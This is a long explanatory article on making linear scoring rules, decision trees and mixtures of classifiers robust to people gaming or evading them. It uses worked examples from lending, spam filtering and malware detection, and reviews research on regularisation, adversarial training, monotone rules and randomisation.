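If a rule pays β for each unit of a behaviour, people keep changing the behaviour until one more unit costs them as much as it earns. This happens at a change of β/c, where c is the rate at which the cost of each further unit rises. The estimated c was 0.48 for outgoing calls and 0.035 for outgoing texts.

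A standard linear rule for guessing who has a high income paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. Under this rule, a typical person would make about 1.3 more calls and send about 11 fewer texts. If everyone changed by the same amount, the researchers could correct for it by adjusting the constant in the rule. The damage comes from differences in gaming ability, which make it hard to tell a high earner from someone who is good at gaming the rule. People at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

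The robust rule's weights account for these responses. For income, this rule cut the deduction for outgoing texts to 0.107 cents, dropped incoming texts, added a small deduction for evening texts and kept most of the payment for calls. Both rules used at most three behaviours so that participants could understand them on a small screen.

In the last phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the user was, for example, a high earner or an intelligent person. The researchers randomly chose each person's rule and whether the app showed it to them. They then measured the root-mean-square error between the actual payments and the payments each person's actual characteristics warranted.

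| Rule | Error when secret | Error when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Showing them the robust rule raised its error by 11%, to only 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule. The difference between the two visible rules was statistically significant across all the characteristics together (p = 0.021) but not for income alone (p = 0.495).

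Across all the rules, 75% of the estimated effects on behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded when people could see it, compared with 39% when they knew only what the app was meant to predict. Secrecy therefore worked in the short run, but nobody in the experiment had months to study a rule or 30 SIM cards to test it with.

The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. In the 2020 version of the paper, the loss from disclosure was 23% for standard rules and about 8% for robust ones. In the 2023 version, it was 17% and 6%. The robust rules avoided roughly 60% to 65% of the loss in all three versions. The researchers also chose characteristics for which the two kinds of rule differed enough to compare. In an appendix published in 2026, Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that this favours rules that are sensitive to manipulation, so the benefit may be smaller for a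 typical rule. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income to begin with.

Sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer, so every response in the experiment was gaming. If a lender's rule rewarded lower debt, some borrowers would also become better risks by paying off what they owe. The model leaves out behaviour that affects the outcome, so the same correction could give debt too little weight and weaken the incentive to pay it off.

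## How should the weights of a linear rule be chosen against evasion?

The best weights depend on how attackers can change their inputs. Weights of similar size protect best against an attacker who makes large changes to a few features, while a few large weights protect better against one who can change every feature slightly. If attackers can only add features, a rule without negative weights is safe. Rules with few weights are the easiest to read, so readability and security conflict most when attackers concentrate on a few features, as spammers do.

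The designer has to make the dual norm of the weights small relative to the gaps. Making all the weights smaller does not help by itself, because halving the weights and the threshold halves both the gap and the dual norm, so every input stays the same distance from the boundary.

### Why penalising the weights is a defence

Many linear rules come from a support vector machine, a training method that tries to put every training example at least one point on the correct side of the threshold. An example's margin is the number of points by which it is on the correct side. For a correctly flagged input, the margin is the gap, and for a misclassified one it is negative. The method charges a hinge loss for any shortfall:

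> loss = max(0, 1 − margin)

It then minimises the total loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Statisticians normally use this penalty, called regularisation, to keep a rule from fitting chance patterns in the training data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that it also defends against an attacker.

Suppose an attacker can change the training examples, with a total budget of c for all of them together. By Hölder's inequality, a change of size s lowers an example's margin by at most s times the dual norm of the weights. Each point of lost margin adds at most one point of loss, so the total loss rises by at most c times the dual norm. The attacker can cause this full increase by spending the whole budget on one example that the rule already misclassifies, because any further drop in its margin adds to the loss. Therefore

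> worst-case total loss = total loss + c × ‖w‖_q

A designer who minimises the right-hand side, which is ordinary regularised training, also minimises the loss under the worst attack.

For example, the weights (2, −2, 4, 1) have a dual norm of 4 for an l1 attacker. If three training examples have margins of 6, 2 and −1, their losses are 0, 0 and 2. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can lower one margin by 2. Lowering the third margin raises that example's loss from 2 to 4, so the total rises by 2, which matches the formula. Lowering the second margin from 2 to 0 would add only 1, and lowering the first from 6 to 4 would add nothing.

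The equality requires the hinge loss and training data on which every linear rule misclassifies at least one example. If all three margins were 3 or more, the same attack would add no loss, and the penalty would only be an upper limit on the added loss. The attacker's changes must also be bounded and symmetric, so that any feature can fall as easily as it can rise. This excludes attackers who can only add words or keywords.

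The remaining condition, a single budget shared by all the examples, fits random noise better than evasion, because each spammer alters his own message and does not share a budget with the others. Xu and colleagues chose a shared budget because separate budgets would allow the worst change to every example at once, which could multiply the penalty by the number of examples. They consider that too pessimistic.

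### Giving every attacker a budget

Adversarial training of a linear rule usually gives each example its own budget, δ. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, show that the dual norm then moves inside the loss:

> worst-case average loss = average of loss(margin − δ × ‖w‖_q)

The reduced margin is positive exactly when the distance formula certifies the example against changes of size δ. When δ = 0.5, the attack reduces the three margins in the illustration to 4, 0 and −3, and raises the total hinge loss from 2 to 5. The example with the largest margin still adds no loss, so this kind of training does not adjust the weights for inputs that are already safe.

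Training a neural network this way requires searching for a harmful change to every example at every step. For a linear rule, the worst change is given by a formula, and the problem is convex, so any minimum a solver finds is the best possible.

General-purpose solvers can still be slow. Ribeiro and colleagues tested their own method on 504 lines of wheat, predicting a trait from the whole genome. Their method finished in under five minutes, while a standard convex solver had not finished after a day. The resulting model explained about 35% of the variation in the trait, compared with 38% for Lasso, a common regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights. The ranges of the two results overlapped widely. Lasso needed repeated trials on held-out data to set its penalty, whereas adversarial training used a default δ.

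That experiment used l-infinity changes. Training against these sets many weights to zero, as Lasso does. Training against l2 changes is more like ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and leaves most of them non-zero. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) describes l2 training as ridge regression whose penalty and learning rate adjust during training.

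*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that, for regression with squared errors, individual and shared budgets are the two ends of one family. With individual budgets, the attacker can change every example by up to δ. With a shared budget, only the root-mean-square of all the changes must stay within δ, so the attacker can change some examples more by changing others less. Suppose a model's errors on two examples are 1 and 7, and a change of size δ can add 1 to an error. With individual budgets, the errors become 2 and 8, and their mean square is 34. With a shared budget, the attacker can add 0.2 to the small error and 1.4 to the large one, which raises the mean square to 36. A designer who expects an attacker with a shared budget therefore has more reason to reduce large errors.

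Designers can also add a separate penalty on the weights to adversarial training. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) calculated which penalty gives the fewest errors under attack. Penalizing the weights with the dual norm of the attacker's distance can do considerably better than the alternatives, and the choice of penalty matters more when attacks are larger and data are scarce. Their calculation assumes independent Gaussian features and very large numbers of features and examples, so it is only a guide for a short scorecard.

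If a linear rule can separate the training data even after every permitted change, the hinge-loss equality no longer applies. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, studied this case for l-infinity changes and the logistic loss, which is smooth but similar to the hinge loss. They proved that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, eventually finds the direction that leaves the largest margin after the attack. But it can be extremely slow. In their two-feature example, the error in the direction shrinks like ln(ln t)/ln t, where t is the number of steps. At that rate, the weights would still be about 11 degrees off after a million steps. For some datasets, the loss also stays well above its minimum for arbitrarily many steps. A designer with a small scorecard can avoid the problem by using an exact solver.

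Choosing δ requires some judgement about the task. If δ is large enough to include changes that alter the correct label, training makes a lender's rule, for example, refuse people who have become good risks.

### Sparse or even weights?

The dual norm differs between attackers, so a rule that resists one of them may be weak against another. Compare two rules that both give an input a gap of 10:

| Weights | l1 cost | l2 cost | l-infinity cost |
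|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 4 | 2 | 1 |

An l1 attacker puts all the change into the feature with the largest weight, so it helps to keep the weights similar in size. An l-infinity attacker changes every feature with a nonzero weight, so it helps to have few such features. Rules of these two kinds are equally hard for an l2 attacker to evade.

Training penalties follow the same pattern. Against an l1 attacker, the matching penalty is on the largest weight. Training can raise any smaller weight up to that size without increasing the penalty, so the weights tend to become even. Against an l-infinity attacker, the matching penalty is on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to zero.

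A short rule has a further weakness if its features are yes/no questions. If a scorecard uses only five questions, an attacker who can change all five answers never has to flip more than five, however many other facts the application contains. A checklist that flags an input when at least three of 20 items apply is just as simple to calculate, but an input that meets 12 of them needs ten flips to evade it. The longer list is harder to remember, but equal weights can make up for some of that because the reader has no points to look up.

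The table holds the gap fixed, but changing the weights usually changes the gap too. Suppose the average flagged example exceeds the average legitimate one by 4 units in feature 1 and is the same in the other three, and the threshold is halfway between the two averages. The average flagged example then has a gap of 10 under the sparse rule and 5 under the even rule. If the averages differ by 4 units in all four features, the gap is still 10 under the sparse rule but 20 under the even rule.

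| Features that differ | Weights | l1 cost | l2 cost | l-infinity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only feature 1 | sparse | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| only feature 1 | even | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| all four | sparse | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| all four | even | 8 | 4 | 2 |

For a pair of averages like these, even weights with the right signs always give the largest l1 distance, and putting all the weight on the feature that differs most always gives the largest l-infinity distance. But real examples are scattered around their averages, and a rule that gives full weight to a feature that is mostly noise will make more mistakes even without an attack.

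These differences explain why some researchers recommend sparsity as a defence and others warn against it. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) considers only l-infinity attacks and uses sparsity in the data, not the weights. Its defence describes each image as a sum of wavelets, which are small wave-like patterns, and keeps only the 2% with the largest coefficients. This removes most of a change that is spread thinly over the whole image.

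They tested this filter on a linear classifier that tells handwritten threes from sevens. Changing every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 0%. With the filter, accuracy fell by about one percentage point if the attacker ignored the filter and by about four if the attacker accounted for it. The supporting theory assumes that the attack does not change which coefficients are the largest, but an attacker who can make big changes to a few pixels may be able to violate this assumption.

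Steunou and colleagues made the features sparse instead. They compared ordinary principal components, which combine all the pixels, with sparse ones that kept about 5% of the weights, and trained a small neural network on each. When the fast gradient sign method changed each pixel by 0.1, accuracy on handwritten digits stayed above 95% with the sparse components and fell below 80% with the ordinary ones. At 0.2, it was about 70% with the sparse components and close to random guessing with the ordinary ones. The sparse components also did better under l2 attacks, although the two performed similarly on digits when the changes were small.

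Neither group tested l1 attacks, the kind that favours even weights. Steunou and colleagues also point out that sparsity increases the certified distance for a given margin, but that the margin itself may shrink. In their experiments, the margin remained competitive.

### Five penalties against spam and malware

Demontis and colleagues tested the choice of penalty against attackers who change few features. They trained support vector machines with five penalties:

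| Penalty | What it adds up | Typical weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | absolute weights | sparse |
| 2-norm (standard) | squared weights | mostly non-zero |
| infinity-norm | only the largest absolute weight | even |
| elastic net | a mix of absolute and squared weights | adjustable sparsity |
| octagonal | a mix of absolute weights and the largest one | between sparse and even |

The spam data came from a 2007 public collection of about 75,000 emails, with 200 yes/no features for the most informative words. The PDF data had about 11,500 files, described by their keyword counts. From each dataset, the researchers drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples at random, used half for training and half for testing, and repeated this five times. The simulated attacker knew the weights. It could add or remove words in the spam test. In the PDF test, it could only add keywords, up to the highest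 count seen in training.

The researchers measured how well each classifier detected malicious samples at false-alarm rates of up to 10% as the attacker changed more features. The infinity-norm machine was the most secure on both datasets, and its performance declined most gradually. The octagonal machine was reasonably secure with far fewer non-zero weights. On images of handwritten digits, the infinity-norm and octagonal machines held up better against l1 attacks, and the standard and elastic-net machines held up better against l2 attacks, in line with the theory.

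The octagonal penalty is

> (1 − ρ) × (sum of absolute weights) + ρ × (largest absolute weight)

where ρ is between 0 and 1. For the sparse rule (5, 0, 0, 0), the penalty is 5 whatever the value of ρ. For the even rule, it is 10 − 7.5ρ, so the two are equal at ρ = 2/3. Below that, the penalty favours the sparse rule, and above it the even one. The designer can therefore choose how much security to give up for a shorter rule.

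Demontis and colleagues also define a measure of evenness:

> evenness = (sum of absolute weights) ÷ (number of features × largest absolute weight)

Evenness is 1 for the even rule and 0.25 for the sparse one. It cannot exceed the share of nonzero weights, so a rule that uses 10 of 200 words scores at most 0.05. But the measure can be misleading when attackers are limited. On the PDF data, the octagonal machine was more secure than the standard one despite having less even weights. The attacker there could only add keywords, so the sizes of the positive weights did not affect the attack.

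The results support the theory, but the experiment was small, with 500 training examples each time. The researchers also chose the strength of each penalty by rewarding evenness and sparsity as well as accuracy, so a standard machine tuned only for accuracy might have performed differently.

### What a dropped feature lets through

A sparse rule also fails if attackers can replace a feature it uses with one it ignores. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) calls this feature cross-substitution. Suppose a spam filter gives "money" a weight of 4 and ignores "cash" because the word was rare in the training mail. A spammer who replaces "money" with "cash" lowers the weighted sum by 4 without making the advertisement less persuasive. If both words had a weight of 4, the swap would not change the sum.

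The l1 distance counts this swap as two changes, one word removed and one added. The cost function that Li and Vorobeychik propose assigns zero cost to replacing a word with an equivalent, such as a synonym or a misspelling like "claerance". A certificate based on ordinary distance is too optimistic because a spammer can exceed the certified distance without losing anything.

They measured the effect on two collections of email and one of internet advertisements, using four types of classifier and between 5 and 1,000 features. The attackers used a version of Lowd and Meek's search. Error was typically lowest with a moderate number of features when there was no attack, but the best number tended to be higher under attack. Evasion could account for most of the errors when much of the traffic was malicious. Allowing substitutions of up to two letters made the errors even more frequent.

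Their simpler remedy is to merge equivalent features, so that the filter checks whether an email contains "money", "cash" or any variant of them. This keeps the rule short and stops spammers from evading it by swapping one variant for another, provided that the designer has anticipated the variants they use. The remedy often beat earlier defences on one collection of email but did relatively poorly on the other.

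The other remedy treats training as a game in which the designer chooses the weights first and the attackers respond. A mixed-integer program finds weights that do well against a list of attacks. The method then computes new attacks on those weights, adds them to the list and solves the program again, repeating until no new attacks appear. This method had the lowest error in all the comparisons. Although the program included a penalty that favours sparse weights, its solutions used more features as the attackers' query budget grew. The budgets in the main comparisons were only 5 and 10 queries, far fewer than the thousands Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers used.

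### Rules that additions cannot evade

A classifier is monotone if its score never falls when a feature rises. A linear rule is monotone exactly when it has no negative weights, which is why additions can't evade such a rule. Adversarial training leads to a monotone rule if the attacker can make unlimited additions, because even one small negative weight would then let the attacker cause unlimited loss.

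The drawback of a monotone rule is that increasing a feature can never lower an input's score. With the weights (2, −2, 4, 1) and a threshold of 20, the spam email (5, 0, 4, 4) scores 30 and is flagged, while the legitimate email (5, 8, 4, 4) scores 14 and passes. The second email is the first with eight units of feature 2 added, so no monotone rule can flag the first and pass the second. The designer has to miss the spam, block the legitimate email or find another feature that separates them.

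*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a study by Incer and colleagues in which a monotone malware detector caught about 13% less malware, and proposes a design that loses less. A small neural network rates each feature of an Android app on many scales. The detector keeps only the highest rating on each scale and adds these up with non-negative weights. Adding harmless features can't lower a maximum, so it can't cancel out evidence of malware the way it can in an ordinary weighted sum.

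Herzog and colleagues tested the detector on 224,965 apps. Their attackers could insert up to 100 pieces of code taken from harmless apps into each malicious one. None of the five attacks removed anything, so the detector's design ensured that none evaded it. The detector also matched the best existing detectors when nobody attacked it, which is the more informative result. But a person can't read the network that produces the ratings, so the gain in accuracy comes with a loss of transparency.

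Attackers who can remove or disguise features can still evade monotone rules. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compared monotone classifiers with neural networks trained to resist both insertions and deletions. The monotone classifiers were provably robust to insertions on a larger share of malicious files, but the networks were more robust when attackers could also delete parts of a file.

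The lender's weighted score has the same limitation. Its weights for debt and missed payments are positive, so no applicant gains by adding debt, but every applicant gains by reducing it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) recommends choosing features that attackers can only increase, and proves that any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotone one on suitably processed features. A lender could follow this advice by using an applicant's highest debt over the past two years instead of their current debt. Moving a loan to a relative's name just before applying would then not change the score, but paying the loan off wouldn't change it either.

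## What protects decision trees and systems of several transparent models?

A decision tree is harder to evade if few inputs lie close to its thresholds. Training methods that choose such thresholds can take only seconds, but they protect only against small changes to an input. An organisation can also keep several equally accurate models and switch between them, or choose one at random for each input. This can stop attackers who prepared for a single model, but does much less against those who prepared for all of them. The extra models can reveal training data and give similar people different decisions.

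### Choosing a threshold with the attacker in mind

Ordinary training tries many thresholds for each test in a tree and keeps the one that best separates the labels. Robust training assumes an attacker can move every example by up to a fixed amount and scores each threshold by the worst result the attacker can cause.

Suppose a lender has records of ten past borrowers and uses a test that refuses anyone whose debt, as a percentage of income, is above a threshold. The five who repaid had debts of 20, 26, 32, 38 and 39 percent, and the five who defaulted had debts of 41, 48, 54, 60 and 66 percent. The attacker can raise or lower any debt by up to 3 percentage points.

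A threshold of 40 makes no errors without an attack, but the borrowers at 38, 39 and 41 can all cross it, so the attacker can cause three errors. A threshold of 44 wrongly approves the borrower at 41, whether or not anyone attacks. Nobody else can cross it, because the borrower at 39 can rise only to 42 and the one at 48 can drop only to 45.

| Threshold | Errors without attack | Errors under attack | Impurity without attack | Impurity under attack |
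|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 44 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Ordinary training chooses a threshold of 40, while robust training moves it out of the crowded stretch between 38 and 41 into the gap above. Training programs usually measure impurity instead of counting errors. The Gini impurity of a group is the chance that two random draws from it have different labels, and the table averages it over the two sides of the threshold, weighted by their sizes. Moving everyone who can cross the threshold does not always maximise impurity. If one borrower from each side crosses, two pure groups become mixed, but if everyone crosses, the groups swap places and stay pure. An exact method must therefore find the most harmful combination of crossings.

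No classifier that uses only debt can guarantee fewer than one error here, because the borrowers at 39 and 41 can both submit a debt of 40, and the lender has to give both the same answer.

The right threshold also depends on who is likely to attack. If only future defaulters manipulate their debt, and only downwards, thresholds of 40 and 44 both allow one error under attack, but 40 makes none without an attack. Choosing 44 to prepare for an unrealistic attacker would then reduce the lender's accuracy without preventing any errors under attack.

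Chen and colleagues introduced robust splitting of this kind in 2019. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos explain in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) that the method's extra computation grows logarithmically, or stays constant in an approximate version. Groot, which Vos and Verwer published in 2021, finds the best split under attack with only constant extra computation.

These methods choose one split at a time, so a good first split may lead to a poor tree. Vos and Verwer also developed a version in which an optimisation solver chooses the whole tree at once. A training example counts as an error if the attacker can move it to a leaf with the wrong label, so the solver doesn't need a separate search for attacks. If the solver finishes, it has proved that no other tree of the permitted size makes fewer errors on the training data under attack.

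### Accuracy under attack and training time

Gerlach and colleagues compared eight ways of training tree ensembles on six datasets. For each dataset, they looked for an attack size that would make an ordinary random forest misclassify about a tenth of the inputs it had classified correctly. The table shows median results for online payment fraud and for Ionosphere, a small set of radar signals.

| Method | Fraud: accuracy | Fraud: under attack | Fraud: training time | Ionosphere: accuracy | Ionosphere: under attack | Ionosphere: training time |
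|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.3 s | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.2 s |
| Forest with Chen and colleagues' splits | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.2 s | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.3 s |
| Forest with Groot splits | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.5 s | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.5 s |
| Robust Boost | 0.78 | 0.78 | 47 min | 0.92 | 0.90 | 36 s |
| Treant | did not finish | did not finish | over the limit | 0.91 | 0.88 | 48 min |

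Robust Boost adds trees one after another to improve the worst-case result, and Treant uses a slower robust splitting method. Each method had 48 hours per dataset for training, tuning and verification, but Treant needed more on the three largest datasets. The two robust forests lost almost no ordinary accuracy and trained in seconds, so they offer the best trade-off.

The gain on the fraud data may be exaggerated. The ordinary forest lost most of its accuracy there, although the attack was meant to defeat only about a tenth of its correct decisions, and Gerlach and colleagues don't explain the difference. On a German credit dataset, the first four methods in the table scored between 0.69 and 0.72 under attack. These scores are unimpressive because 70% of the borrowers were good risks, so a model that approved everyone would score 0.70 with or without an attack. Gerlach and colleagues warn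 that a model can look robust because it usually predicts the most common label.

These models are all ensembles, which makes them hard to read, and they are also slow to certify. Verifying the two robust forests took 10 to 100 times as long as training them, and verification time for ordinary forests grew roughly exponentially with the depth and number of trees. Robust splitting also works for a single short tree, whose owner can certify an input by measuring its distance to each leaf.

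### Robust trees among equally accurate ones

A designer may not need a special training method to get a robust tree. For short trees, a program can list the whole Rashomon set, meaning every tree that scores close to the best, and the designer can search that list for a robust one. *The Rashomon Set Has It All* (2025) tested this idea on seven measures of trustworthiness, using data from high-stakes decisions. For each measure, the set almost always contained a tree that matched or beat the methods designed for that measure.

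The comparison considered each measure separately, so the most robust tree may not be the fairest. A tree that matches a specialised method also isn't necessarily safe. The one-flip attacks described earlier fooled nearly every tree in three Rashomon sets, and a tree trained for robustness may be just as fragile when an attacker can change a whole answer.

### Switching to a different rule

An organisation that discovers an attack can replace its model with another from the Rashomon set without retraining. Hsu and colleagues call this reactive robustness, and for linear rules they calculated how much of an attack carries over to the replacement. If the attacker moves a flagged input straight towards the first rule's boundary, the second rule's weighted sum falls by

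> length of the change × l2 norm of the second rule's weights × cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights

The cosine is 1 if the two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

In the running example, the rule with weights (2, −2, 4, 1) gives an input a gap of 10, and the shortest l2 change that evades it has a length of 2. Suppose a second rule has weights (3, −3, 0, 2), with a norm of 4.69, and gives the same input a gap of 8. The cosine between the two weight vectors is about 0.60, so the change lowers the second rule's sum by about 2 × 0.60 × 4.69 ≈ 5.6. This is less than the gap of 8, so the second rule still flags the input.

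Shifting the boundary without rotating it leaves the cosine at 1, so it provides little protection. The second rule also has to be about as accurate as the first, which is possible only if noticeably different weights can predict well on the same data.

Trees have no weights to compare, so Hsu and colleagues compare the labels the trees predict. On a set of attacked inputs, the accuracy of two trees can differ by at most the share of inputs on which the trees disagree. If the attacked tree gets 10% right, a replacement that gets 60% right must disagree with it on at least half of the inputs.

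They tested this on six datasets, including the COMPAS, credit default and FICO data from the one-flip attacks. The Rashomon sets contained between about 100,000 and 1.5 million trees. The researchers attacked the best tree in each set and measured how accurately the others labelled the altered inputs. Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on ordinary inputs tended to label the altered ones more accurately. The rank correlation was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four. It may have been weaker on the other two because the trees there were more alike.

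An attacker who knows several of the models can also try to fool them all at once. Hsu and colleagues tested this on 100 examples from each dataset, using up to ten trees chosen to differ as much as possible. They searched for changes to the examples that would fool every chosen tree. The more trees the attack had to fool, the more accurate the worst-performing tree remained.

That attacker was not very flexible, since a change that fools seven trees out of ten could be more useful than failing to fool all ten. Hsu and colleagues also count computing time as an obstacle, because their search takes exponential time. But the mixed-integer program for attacking ensembles could be adapted to require the wrong label from each tree separately, which might make the search practical for a few short trees.

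One test of switching between models used ten image classifiers that recognise animals through readable concepts and share most of their internal structure. Attacking one network cut its accuracy from 97.3% to 44.0%, and the same altered images cut the average accuracy of the others to 61.7%. Switching to another network therefore recovered about 18 points on average, but two-thirds of the damage remained.

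### What the extra models reveal

A single short tree reveals little about the people in its training data. Hsu and colleagues proved that the information a tree can carry grows at most in proportion to its number of leaves times the logarithm of the number of features. But each additional tree divides the same people differently, so together the trees narrow down what the data could have been.

To measure this leak, the researchers trained Rashomon sets on 100 examples at a time and released up to 200 trees to a program that reconstructs training data. The reconstruction became more accurate as they released more trees, and trees that differed widely revealed more than similar ones. This variety also made one of the trees more likely to survive an attack on the best one. On COMPAS, each one-unit drop in reconstruction error came with a rise of about two units in accuracy under attack. On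 FICO, the rise was about one unit.

With only 100 examples, each person has a large influence on the trees, so the leak may be smaller for a real lender with more data. Hsu and colleagues also show that changing a few records in a large dataset barely changes the Rashomon set, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular person was in the data.

One recommendation is to keep most of the models private. But an organisation that often switches between models will still expose one after another, and attackers may be able to copy each from its answers and explanations.

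### When one change defeats every rule

The cosine formula describes an attacker who prepared for the first rule only. An attacker who knows both rules can look for a change that evades both. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2023) describes this problem using vulnerability regions. A rule's vulnerability region contains every altered input within the attacker's budget that fools the rule. A single change can fool several rules exactly when their regions all share at least one altered input.

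For two linear rules, the answer depends on the input's distance from each boundary and on the angle between the weights. If the input is 2 units from both boundaries, the shortest l2 change that fools both has a length of 2 divided by the cosine of half the angle:

| Angle between the weights | Shortest change that fools both |
|---|---|
| 0° | 2 |
| 60° | 2.31 |
| 90° | 2.83 |
| 120° | 4 |
| 180° | none exists |

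An attacker with a budget of 2.5 can fool both linear rules when the angle between them is 60°, but only one when it is 90°. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues saw this pattern when they attacked pairs of linear rules at increasing angles. Their attack fooled both rules until the regions stopped overlapping, and only one after that.

In the running example, the angle is about 53°. The change (−1.12, 1.12, −1.22, −0.64) has length 2.10 and closes both the first rule's gap of 10 and the second rule's gap of 8. The second rule stops an attacker who uses the old change of length 2, but an attacker who prepares for both rules needs a change only 5% longer. An l-infinity attacker needs no adjustment, because the best change against the first rule already closes the second rule's gap.

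Sometimes no change, however large, can fool every rule at once. If all the gaps are positive and the features have no limits, this happens exactly when the weight lists can be multiplied by non-negative numbers, not all zero, so that they add up to zero. For example, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to zero, so any change that lowers two of the weighted sums must raise the third.

Sensible rules for the same task rarely conflict like this. If they all assign higher risk scores to more debt and more missed payments, lowering both features reduces every score. An attacker who can lower these features far enough will evade all the rules, so the extra rules can only make evasion harder.

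Finding the change that fools the most rules is NP-hard when there are many rules. However, Perdomo and Singer (2019) show in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* that an attacker can find it efficiently for a fixed number of linear rules. The rules divide the input space into convex regions, and the attacker finds the nearest point in each one by solving a quadratic program. Three rules with two labels each create at most eight regions, so NP-hardness does not protect a small system.

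### Choosing a rule at random

A defender can keep several rules in use and pick one at random for each input, instead of switching rules after an attack. Researchers call this a mixture. If an attacker can fool either of two rules but not both with the same change, choosing between them with equal probability limits the attacker's chance of success to 50%. If one change fools both rules, the random choice doesn't help.

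The attacker can also try again. A spammer who gets through half the time needs two attempts on average, which takes almost no effort. A loan applicant may have to wait months between attempts, so a random draw protects a lender better than it protects a spam filter.

Experiments can make mixtures look safer than they are if the attacks are too weak. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues trained mixtures of image classifiers with two existing methods designed to make the members differ, then attacked them. One mixture of three networks labelled 90.1% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 33.3% under a standard attack adapted to mixtures, to 14.4% under an attack designed for them, and to 0.1% under the researchers' own attack, which adds one network at a time to its list of targets. A mixture of eight networks did better against l2 changes, with an accuracy of 29.0% under the researchers'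 attack.

Random choice also makes rules harder to copy. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, start from the general result that if a defender can efficiently learn a type of classifier from examples, an attacker can efficiently learn a close copy from the classifier's labels. The attacker's task is easier in one way, because a perfect copy exists. The learned copy may still be wrong about unusual inputs, including some disguises.

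If the defender alternates at random between two rules, no single copy can be right every time. Its lowest possible error rate is

> Δ × the smaller of p and 1 − p

where Δ is the share of inputs on which the rules disagree and p is the chance of using the first one. An even draw maximises this error. But two accurate rules can't disagree very often. If their error rates are 3% and 5%, they disagree on at most 8% of inputs, so the best copy is wrong at most 4% of the time. When Vorobeychik and Li tested spam filters, the advantage of random choice faded as the defender's training data grew, probably because the two filters became more alike.

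They then worked out when a defender should randomise. Against a targeted attack, which here means one carefully made input, the defender does best to choose either rule with equal probability, even if one is more accurate. The attacker then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, which is 96% if the rules disagree on 8% of inputs. Against attacks that affect many inputs indiscriminately, the defender should usually use only the more accurate rule.

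The 96% figure is based on the assumption that the two rules disagree about a disguise as often as about ordinary inputs, which may be far from true. In the running example, the change prepared for the first rule always fails against the second, but a slightly longer change always works against both.

Another randomised defence adds noise to each input before classifying it. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, proved that if the decision boundary is flat near the input, the attacker's best strategy is still to move the input straight towards the boundary, even without knowing how the defender chooses the noise.

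### Equal treatment and explanations

A lender that chooses between two rules at random for each application will sometimes approve one applicant and refuse another with an identical application. If the rules disagree on 8% of applicants, a 50/50 draw decides the outcome for that 8%. More disagreement makes the system harder to copy, but it also leaves more decisions to chance.

Trees in a large Rashomon set can disagree on many cases. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports a set of over two million trees in which about 52% of cases received conflicting predictions. Any two of those trees may disagree much less often, since a case counts as conflicting even if only one tree differs from the rest. A lender can reduce the unfairness by using one rule for everyone and switching only when it detects an attack, but people who apply after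 the switch may still get different answers from those who applied before it.

Random choice also makes explanations less reliable. In the running example, a lender might draw the first rule and recommend its l2 counterfactual. If the applicant makes that change and the lender then draws the second rule, the input still has a gap of 2.4 and the lender refuses again. Recommending the change of length 2.10 would avoid this, but it would also show an attacker how to evade both rules.

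Combining the rules into a fixed one avoids the random draw. Adding their scores just produces another linear rule, with one flat boundary. A majority vote can be harder to evade if attacks don't tend to fool the same members together. Hsu and colleagues proved that if an attack fools each of 51 models 30% of the time, independently of the others, it fools the majority at most about 1.2% of the time. If the failures may have correlations of up to 0.5, the proven limit rises to 73%. An attacker who knows the models will look for changes that fool many of them at once, so independence is unlikely.

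A lender could also refuse anyone whom either rule flags. In the running example, the attacker would then need a change of 2.10, whereas with a random draw, a change of 1.71 gets past the second rule and so succeeds half the time. The combined rule treats identical applicants alike, and a reader can check it by calculating two scores. But like the OR rules described earlier, it refuses more good borrowers.
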